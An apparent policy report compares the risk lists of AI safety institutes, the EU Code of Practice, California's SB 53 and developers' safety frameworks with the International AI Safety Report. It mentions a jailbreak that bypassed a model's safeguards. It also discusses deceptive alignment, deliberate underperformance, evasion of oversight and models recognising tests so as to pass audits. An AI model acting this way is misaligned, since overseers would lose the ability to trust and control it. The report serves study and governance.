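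If these comparisons are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the security expert Alex Stamos agreed. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. The government could still reply that one successful bypass makes a worse one more likely, and that only Fable's safeguards kept its users from the abilities of Mythos. The finding would then matter as a warning about the safeguards, even if the flaws were ordinary.

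Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of attempts but also refused more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but no other public source confirms this. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June. Fable became available again on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

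OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated 26 June. About 20 customers got access. OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the company's own threshold for cyber risk, so the request went further than its framework required. Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity drew the government's attention, according to Quartz (2026). CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

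Accounts differ on whether the government gave permission. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that companies decide when to release a model, and that the June order rules out compulsory licensing. But Anthropic had just lost the use of two models through export controls, which are compulsory, so a company in OpenAI's position would have had good reason to treat a government request as effectively compulsory too.

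The two cases show that a test in one domain can affect a release within days, even without a published threshold. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It proposed judging each jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability if other models could do the same work.

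### Who gets to test first

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit over it (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

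Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. An official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. The US dropped the request in October, but for a time the UK institute, which had the longer list of risks, could not test one of the strongest models.

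### Joint tests across countries

Ten countries and the EU agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as coordinator. The new name omits "safety", as do the new names of the institutes in London and Washington, and reflects the members' main joint work until then, which was comparing methods.

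They have published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subjects | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, invented facts, ability in different languages | Several institutes test the same model |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Ten, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili | Privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, resistance to jailbreaks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, marked by an AI judge and by people |
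| July 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, acting as agents | English and others | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity | Tasks from public benchmarks |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in November 2024. Singapore led the multilingual exercise. In July 2025 it also led the work on leaks and fraud, while the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The American institute is not listed as a participant in either 2025 exercise.

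The multilingual exercise found that safeguards varied in strength between languages and between kinds of harm. It also found that the AI judge and the human markers sometimes disagreed, and that their level of agreement varied too. This makes the differences in safeguards harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 out of 100 prompts in both English and Telugu. If the judge misses one in 20 harmful answers in English but one in four in Telugu, it will report 19 in English and 15 in Telugu, and the model will wrongly appear safer in Telugu.

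Translating prompts can distort the results before anyone marks an answer. A prompt about defrauding a pension scheme may make little sense in a country where few people have pensions, and a confused answer may look like a refusal. The participants concluded that they needed translations adapted to local culture, clearer instructions for human markers and more thorough checks on the AI judge. The institutes found it hard to run the same test even though they had agreed on which risks to cover.

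Institutes that test agents must also decide which tools an agent has, how many steps it may take and how many attempts count as a fair trial. An institute that allows 20 steps could report that an agent failed to break into a system, while one that allows 200 could report that it succeeded, and both reports would be correct. The participants in July 2025 therefore focused on methods and warned readers not to treat the results as a ranking of models.

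The exercises covered different subjects from those at the top of the British and American agendas. None of the three covered biological or chemical weapons, probably because institutes can share a prompt about identity theft more easily than one about a pathogen. The February 2025 exercise covered privacy and intellectual property. The Report dropped its separate headings for both a year later.

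### Institutes with other priorities

Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to evaluating AI safety in September 2024. It names ten things to examine, including toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and whether people can understand how a system reached its answer. A company could use the guide to check a customer service chatbot, while the British and American lists would be little help for that. But the guide is advice to evaluators, so it is weaker evidence of what the institute itself tests than published results would be.

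Singapore's media and technology regulator, a partner of the national institute, organised a red-teaming challenge in late 2024. Participants from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific looked for cultural stereotypes in language models. A tester in London might not recognise an insulting assumption about a region of Indonesia, so spreading the work across countries can reveal bias that testers in one country would miss even with a larger budget.

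Japan and Singapore therefore still test for bias and privacy risks, as does the network in its joint work, but the two institutes with the best access to unreleased models concentrate on other risks. As a result, a biased model may reach the public before any government tester has checked it for bias.

### The institutes' agendas beside the Report's headings

The table compares the second edition's eight headings with the UK institute's six current domains, the American mandate, the joint exercises and Japan's guide. The table also includes two former headings, bias and privacy. A dash means the subject does not appear in the public list or exercise.

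| Heading in the Report | UK institute | US center | Joint exercises | Japan's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Criminal misuse | – | Crime, fraud | Toxic output |
| Influence and manipulation | Human influence | Foreign influence through adversaries' models | – | Misinformation and manipulation |
| Cyberattacks | Cyber misuse | Named priority | July 2025 | Security of the AI system itself |
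| Biological and chemical risks | Dual-use science | Named priority | – | – |
| Reliability challenges | – | – | Invented facts, November 2024 | Robustness |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Only covert behaviour in adversaries' models | – | – |
| Labour market impacts | Partly, under societal resilience | – | – | – |
| Risks to human autonomy | Partly, through research on emotional use | – | – | – |
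| Bias (until 2026) | On the 2023 agenda, not among the six domains | – | – | Fairness |
| Privacy (until 2026) | On the 2023 agenda, not among the six domains | – | February and July 2025 | Privacy |
| How the list relates to the Report | Same ground; one name in common with the interim report | Same ground for malicious use | Same ground | Same ground |

None of the four institutes organises its tests by the Report's three categories. The UK institute comes closest to covering all eight headings. It covers seven at least in part, six through named domains and one through its research on emotional use. The American center fully covers only cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. The institutes overlap with the Report only in subject matter, which they could have taken from the Bletchley summit, their security services or one another.

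The two categories that appear on both the British and American lists are also the best suited to testing on a single model. The joint exercises follow this pattern less closely because they focused on harms that many countries could discuss openly.

### What nobody outside can count

A dash in the American column means that the center has not publicly named that risk, though it may still test for it. Most of the center's 40 or more evaluations are unpublished, and the benchmark of hacking abilities that the June order called for is classified. The UK institute also keeps its chemistry and biology questions private, since publishing them would help both attackers and developers who wanted to train a model to pass the tests.

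Public documents probably understate how much of the institutes' testing concerns malicious use, because testers have the strongest reasons to keep work on weapons and hacking secret. If so, a count of published tests would make the testing look more evenly spread across the Report's risk categories than it is. But the institutes may also keep some tests for loss of control secret, and outsiders can't tell how many.

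The American center has become harder to follow during 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that officials told the center in June to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect. On 30 June Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center resume publishing, in a letter that praised its public comparisons of Chinese and American models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

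The pause had at least one exception. The center's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the news of the pause. If officials allow reports on Chinese models but hold back those on American ones, the published results will mislead readers about what the center tests and which models are dangerous.

In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Its testing agenda could now change even if the list on its website stays the same.

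## Have laws and codes copied the Report's categories?

Neither the EU nor California has copied the Report's three categories into its rules. The EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 both cover weapons, hacking and loss of control, as the Report does, but governments and legislators had listed those dangers before the Report existed. The clearest example of copying is a 2025 expert report for California's governor, which restates the three categories and credits the Report for them. The opening section of Senate Bill 53 then used some of the expert report's wording but left out the systemic risks.

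### How the EU's Code chooses risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, by which it means large-scale harm from what those models can do. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies two ways to identify the risks they must deal with.

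Every company that signs must address four risks. One is that a model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The other two are large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

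The company draws up its own list of other possible risks, starting from five things a model might threaten: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to privacy, the environment and economic security, as well as discrimination and concentration of power. Another example, "non-human welfare", has never had a heading in the Report. The company then decides which risks on its list are systemic risks from its own model.

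Once a company has identified a risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable before the model goes on the market. A company that signs must therefore test for hacking. But it could consider discrimination, conclude that the risk is not specific to its model's most advanced capabilities, and run no further tests for it.

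The Code also requires testers to draw out at least as much of a model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could, and to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

The Report sorts risks by how harm happens, while the Code's five types describe what is harmed. The Report would classify an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's computers as malicious use, but under the Code it could threaten public health, safety and public security at once. Samwald and colleagues treat invented facts, bias and poor reliability mainly as model tendencies that could lead to a systemic risk, so some of the Report's malfunctions appear in the Code as causes of harm.

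The two lists define risks differently even where they use the same name. In the Report, loss of control means that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The Code's definition is broader because it includes models that people cannot reliably shut down, such as one that fails to respond to one shutdown command in ten.

### Where the four compulsory risks came from

The EU's AI Office published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 (CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). Two more drafts followed in December and March, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025)). The first draft sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source (Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*), and the final text keeps that structure.

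The first draft came out more than two months before the Report's first edition, so its structure did not come from that edition. The drafters could have read the interim report, which had been public for six months, but that report did not sort risks by type, nature and source either.

Samwald and colleagues write that the list of four compulsory risks takes account of "international approaches" and refer to recital 110 of the AI Act, but they do not credit the Report. A recital explains the purpose of a law without imposing duties. Recital 110 lists dangers that international approaches had already identified, including "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive hacking and disinformation.

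The phrase about misuse and control also appears in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which suggests that it came from the summit that commissioned the Report. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out, so the Act gave the Code's drafters a source, independent of the Report, for something close to all four risks.

The Code's instructions for identifying other risks do not list the Report among their example sources, though it would have fit there. They tell companies to consider information from the AI Office, the EU's own scientific panel, and initiatives that the AI Office endorses, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A company could still use the Report, because the Code suggests literature reviews as one way to gather information about a risk.

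### Why labour markets are not on the compulsory list

The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter published a statement with it, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They wanted the Act's duties to apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The statement does not mention jobs, but this principle would exclude most job losses. The drafters assumed that between 5 and 15 companies would have to meet the duties.

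Job losses often fail that test. A call centre may be able to replace half its staff with a cheap, two-year-old model, and extra checks on the newest model would not save those jobs.

The principle does not exclude every effect on employment. If a new agent could do an accountant's whole job for the first time, the resulting unemployment might well be specific to frontier capabilities. A company could assess that risk under "economic security", one of the Code's examples, but nothing obliges it to conclude that the risk is systemic.

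The principle also does not fully explain why manipulation is a compulsory category. Older models can also write propaganda, and the harm depends heavily on how many people see it. Recital 110 may explain more, because it covers disinformation but not employment. However, it also covers bias and privacy, which the drafters left for companies to consider. The final choice probably involved judgement and negotiation as well as the legal text, since the drafters describe "difficult trade-offs" and several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and independent experts.

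### The people who worked on both the Report and the Code

Three working groups wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing risks, Bengio the group on technical measures to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair of Bengio's group, was a lead writer of the Report's first edition, and Schaake was one of its senior advisers.

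The overlap shows that some of the Code's drafters knew the Report's categories well and could have borrowed them, which makes the lack of borrowing more informative. The Report's chair helped lead the drafting, but the Code does not sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk seems to have mattered more, as one would expect in a document meant to help companies comply with the Act.

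Shared authorship cannot show which project influenced the other. Bengio was still working on the first edition when the Code's first draft came out, so he could have taken an idea from either project to the other, or brought it to both from earlier work. His position also does not show that he chose the four risks, because another group was responsible for assessing risks. Better evidence would be a draft that changed its list of risks soon after an edition of the Report came out, with a note from the drafters giving the Report as the reason.

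### California's expert report

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, to advise the state. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

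Li and colleagues adopt all three of the International AI Safety Report's categories and state that they "build directly upon" the Report. They define each category and give examples that cover all 13 headings in the first edition, from cloned voices to copyright.

Li and colleagues also borrow the Report's evidence dilemma for their main argument, that one answer to a lack of evidence about AI is for governments to adopt rules that produce some. They therefore discuss making companies disclose more, giving outside researchers access to models and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents. The Report makes no policy recommendations, so they took this step themselves.

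The rest of the expert report uses the three categories much less and is organised around policy tools such as transparency and incident reporting. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), who drafted it for the three leaders, say in the summary that it does not cover AI's effects on labour or the environmental impact of data centres. They understood the governor's request to be mainly about frontier models. The expert report therefore includes these two systemic risks from the Report when it describes the problem, but gives no advice on them.

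Here too, some of the same people were involved. Rishi Bommasani, one of the California text's two lead writers, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who also worked on it, had both been writers of the Report's first edition. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the EU Code, reviewed the March 2025 draft. Li and colleagues openly credit the Report, so the borrowing doesn't have to be inferred from this overlap. But the overlap does mean that their choice of the Report as a foundation was less independent than it would have been if the group had no ties to it.

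### What Senate Bill 53 took from the expert report

Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, a narrower successor to the bill he had vetoed, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties concern "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

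The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The link to the Report is easiest to see in the legislature's findings, the opening passages where it explains why it acted. In one finding, the legislature warns of "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. "Malicious uses" and "malfunctions" are two of the Report's three category names, in the Report's order.

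The law's examples can be traced too. Li and colleagues summarise the Report's view of which risks have growing but unclear evidence. They list widespread effects on jobs, followed by "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". In the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis of the bill, the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener, quoted only the part after jobs. The finding in the final law has the same three examples and also omits jobs.

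But the definition of catastrophic risk, not the findings, sets out what a developer should assess, and most of that definition is older than the Report. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April 2024, describes the vetoed bill's list of harms, which included weapons capable of mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by a model acting autonomously. The interim report came out the following month.

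The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that by 27 March 2025 the new bill had a similar list, which also included a model evading its developer's or user's control. The amendment came two months after the Report's first edition and nine days after the date of the experts' draft, so either could have prompted it. But the vetoed bill had already required some developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and had addressed harm that a model might cause by itself.

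There was also an older American source, the executive order President Biden signed in October 2023. It singled out models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Those three concerns closely match the ones in Senate Bill 53. The order came out before the Bletchley summit commissioned the Report, so Wiener could have written much the same definition without the Report.

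Legislators saw the Report's three categories. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, cites the Report and explains each category. But the committee named the vetoed bill, the EU's AI Act and the expert report as the inspirations for Senate Bill 53. The core of the definition was already more than five months old by the time of the hearing.

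The expert report contributed more clearly to the definition through its advice on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what older technology such as search engines already creates. Li and colleagues advised policymakers to concentrate on this risk, and the committee cited their advice when it explained the definition. The final law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, so a model does not create a catastrophic risk by repeating a passage from a chemistry textbook.

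The legislature also made the definition narrower than the Report's idea of malicious use. The March version covered any cyberattack that caused enough harm, while the final law covers one that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang used a model to attack a power grid and directed it at every step, the Report would call that malicious use, but it may fall outside the cyberattack part of the definition. The attack would fit that part much better if the gang gave the model a target and left it running overnight.

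### What developers have to assess

Senate Bill 53 places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risk, and summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of risk from using models inside the company.

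The law does not specify testing methods. The Assembly committee noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess these risks. Two companies could publish very different tests for biological weapons risk and both comply. The EU Code is much more specific about the quality of tests, but signing it is voluntary.

The table uses the headings of the Report's first edition, because the Code and Senate Bill 53 both date from 2025, and adds human autonomy from the second. "Compulsory" means every company that signs the Code must assess the risk. "To consider" means the Code lists the risk, or a similar one, as an example for the company to think about. Entries for Senate Bill 53 apply only above its thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage. A dash means the instrument does not name the risk.

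| Heading in the Report | EU Code, safety chapter (July 2025) | Senate Bill 53 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content | To consider: false content, child abuse material, intimate images | Only extortion or theft by a model without human oversight |
| Manipulation of public opinion | Compulsory | – |
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Cyberattacks without human oversight |
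| Biological and chemical attacks | Compulsory, with radiological and nuclear risks | Expert-level help, including with radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Reliability issues | A possible source of systemic risk | – |
| Bias | To consider: discrimination | – |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Evading the developer's or user's control |
| Labour market | To consider, if it threatens economic security | – |
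| Global AI research and development divide | – | – |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | To consider: concentration of power, critical sectors | – |
| Environment | To consider | – |
| Privacy | To consider | – |
| Copyright | – (the Code covers it separately) | – |
| Human autonomy (added in 2026) | To consider: public mental health | – |

The Code's compulsory list covers three of the four headings under malicious use and one of the three malfunctions, but none of the systemic risks. Senate Bill 53 is narrower, and its thresholds rule out most of what the Report calls systemic. For example, a million people could lose their jobs to AI over five years without any one incident causing deaths or property damage.

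The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries of serious AI incidents starting in January 2027. By January 1 of that year, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, taking account of scientific literature and international standards. The Report could inform that review, but the review concerns who has to assess catastrophic risk, not which risks are on the list.

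## Which risks do AI developers test, and which do they leave out?

In their safety frameworks, AI developers mainly promise to test for help with biological or chemical weapons, for cyberattacks and, increasingly, for loss of control. About half of the frameworks also cover AI that automates AI research, which the Report does not list as a risk. No framework lists effects on labour markets or human autonomy. Developers also test for factual errors and bias, but they mostly report those results outside their frameworks, where they haven't promised in advance how they will respond to a bad score.

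### Twelve frameworks counted

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report lists the risks that 12 developers' frameworks cover. The companies use different names for similar risks, so in the table, a framework covers a subject if its entry in that list names the subject or gives an example of it. Cohere's "malware", for example, counts as cyberattacks. One framework can count towards several subjects.

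| Heading in the Report | Frameworks out of 12 | Unclear or notable cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | 1 | Cohere, for child sexual exploitation |
| Influence and manipulation | 3 | Google, NVIDIA and G42 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | 9 without Cohere's "malware" and Anthropic's entry, which is marked "under assessment" |
| Biological and chemical risks | 11 | Naver gives these weapons only as an example of misuse |
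| Reliability challenges | 1 | Cohere, for insecure code |
| Loss of control | 6 | Only xAI and Naver use the term; the others list autonomy, misalignment or self-replication |
| Labour market impacts | 0 | – |
| Risks to human autonomy | 0 | – |
| Bias (until 2026) | 2 | NVIDIA and Cohere, for unlawful discrimination |
| No heading: automated AI research | 6 | 5 without Microsoft, which includes it under autonomy |

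A stricter rule would lower the count for cyberattacks and cut the count for loss of control to two, but it would not add either of the systemic risks. Nine of the 12 frameworks cover loss of control, automated AI research or both. The frameworks from Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere cover neither.

Unlike the others, Cohere's list has no entry for biological or chemical weapons, and it divides risks into malicious use and harm in ordinary use, such as a discriminatory decision. This resembles the Report's division between malicious use and malfunctions, but the distinction is common enough that Cohere could have arrived at it independently.

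Naming a risk domain does not by itself commit a company to much. Two companies can both list cyberattacks while one tests every new model thoroughly and the other runs a quick check once a year. When METR compared the same 12 frameworks, nine covered how often the company would run evaluations, eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven dealt with capability elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do.

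### How five developers' lists have changed

Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since the Report's list went to press. The table shows when each domain first appeared in five developers' frameworks and what had changed by late 2026.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 2023 | 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
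| Cyberattacks | Under assessment in 2025, no threshold in 2026 | 2023 | May 2024 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Autonomy, misalignment or loss of control | 2023 | 2023 | May 2024 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Automated AI research | By March 2025 | April 2025, as self-improvement | May 2024 | – | – |
| Manipulation | – | 2023, dropped in 2025, back in 2026 | September 2025 | – | June 2026 |

Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its own late that year. Weapons and autonomy were therefore on developers' lists before the interim report came out in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2024) published its first framework that same month, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and could hardly have written it in response to the interim report.

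Coverage of loss of control has spread the most since then. In the Report's list, only Google and xAI among these five developers named loss of control or misalignment, but all five now cover it in some form. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added it to the risks already covered, which were chemical and biological weapons and cybersecurity, and Meta presented the addition as part of evaluating more advanced models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also has a threshold for loss of control, separate from its threshold for advanced autonomy.

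Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 update, described in a later addition to Google DeepMind (2025), introduced another kind of threshold in some domains.

A company may still test for a risk that its framework leaves out. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, although it took effect a week after Fable 5, which had been withdrawn over hacking, became available again. But Anthropic plainly takes hacking seriously. It built a new filter against it in June, and in a proposal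 for government rules it lists offensive cyber operations as one of four risks to prioritise.

### Lists that follow the law

Some recent changes have a documented cause other than the Report. xAI's first draft framework, from February 2025, named two risks, malicious use and loss of control (xAI, 2025). The December version, written to comply with California's law, kept the same two (xAI, 2025). The June 2026 framework has four domains, the same four that the EU's Code of Practice makes compulsory (xAI, 2026). The company attributes the choice to "early analysis", with a footnote that refers to the Code.

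Manipulation is the only new domain, since the earlier category of malicious use already included weapons and hacking, which now have separate entries. But xAI has also started to use the Code's definitions, including the one for loss of control.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The governance framework covers the Code's four compulsory risks, and its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with that of California's law.

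OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows what difference the law made. The company tracked persuasion as a risk in its first framework, in 2023, but dropped it in April 2025, three months after the Report's first edition gave manipulation its own heading. The risk came back in the document about legal duties. If OpenAI had been taking its list of risks from the Report, it would have had a reason to keep persuasion in 2025.

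Companies also influence legislation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislation uses the frameworks as a source. Companies wrote lists of risks, legislators drew on them, and companies then revised their lists to match the laws. This could make the lists more alike even without any influence from the Report.

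Companies only briefly explain how they choose which risks to test when no law dictates the choice. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), Google DeepMind said it chose its domains based on "early research" into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm, but described no formal method. Meta explained in more detail that it started from catastrophic outcomes, traced what could cause them and looked for scenarios in which AI might be enough to do so. This makes Meta's choices easier for outsiders to challenge, because they can dispute individual steps.

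### Tests outside the frameworks

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model and its test results. System cards cover more subjects than frameworks do, including reliability, bias and child safety. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, reviewed the public documents of five large developers and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had both used BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. Neither company's framework had bias on its list.

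The difference affects what a company must do after a bad result. Suppose a new model gives a novice real help with a pathogen and also ranks job applicants with foreign names lower. Under a typical framework, the first result obliges the company to add safeguards or hold the model back. The company reports the second result in the system card and may well fix the problem, but it has not promised to do so before release.

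Anthropic has weakened this distinction by loosening its own commitments. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts that being honest about constraints is better than making commitments the company will not keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

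### One assessment from the inside

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what testing under a framework involves. Anthropic issues these assessments every three to six months to cover all its released models, and some internal ones, together. Most of the August assessment's subjects are easy to place beside the headings in the International AI Safety Report:

| Subject in Anthropic's framework and assessment | Kind of evidence | Heading in the Report |
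|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Biological and chemical risks |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Whether a model can replace scarce world-class specialists | Biological and chemical risks |
| Ability to act covertly | Capability evaluations | Loss of control |
| Hidden misalignment | Audits of behaviour, and experience with earlier models | Loss of control |
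| Misbehaviour inside the company | Monitoring of internal use | Loss of control |
| Automated AI research | The models' abilities and the company's rate of progress | None |

The part on misalignment alone is more than 60 pages long. No single test could settle the question, so Anthropic builds an argument from several claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning a serious flaw that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons for this, but based on any one of them alone, it rates the flaw as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

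Weaker reasons can be combined into a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose two checks would each miss a flaw one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it one time in 25. But if a model can pass both by recognising that it is being tested, the chance that both miss the flaw stays close to one in five. Anthropic's list of the assessment's limitations includes the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

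The assessment also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. A model may find gaps in a long argument that tired staff miss, but its approval is weak evidence when the argument is about whether to trust that model.

The policy sets no thresholds for bias or labour-market risks. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

### What public benchmarks cover

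Prandi and colleagues studied the public question sets that many developers use to compare models. They chose six sets, with 194,955 questions in total, and checked which of the abilities and tendencies in the EU Code each question tested. Most of the questions came from BBQ and MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions.

There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared its labels with those that experts had already given to a sample of 597 questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies.

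The emphasis was almost the reverse of that in the frameworks. The model labelled 104,640 questions as tests of invented facts and 56,249 as tests of bias, but only 31 as tests of offensive hacking and 17 as tests of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It labelled none as tests of evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped these labels under the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess. The last column shows how many questions directly tested the ability most relevant to each risk.

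| Risk in the EU Code | Labels counted towards it | As a share of all questions | Direct tests of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Weapons (chemical to nuclear) | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, 5 on autonomy |

The figure for manipulation is misleading because it includes every question about invented facts or bias, and a question with two labels counts twice. Getting a history question wrong does not show that a model can change a voter's mind. About 0.3% of the questions test manipulation directly.

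The figure for loss of control is also easy to misread, because 813 of its 844 labels are for "misalignment". Prandi and colleagues found that the questions with that label, many of them from philosophy exams, mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer every one correctly and still deceive its users.

The smallest counts are the least certain. A random sample of 597 questions would probably contain none about hacking at the rate the model found them, so the comparison with experts could reveal little about how well the model recognised them. But even if it missed nine out of ten, the true total would be only about 310 hacking questions.

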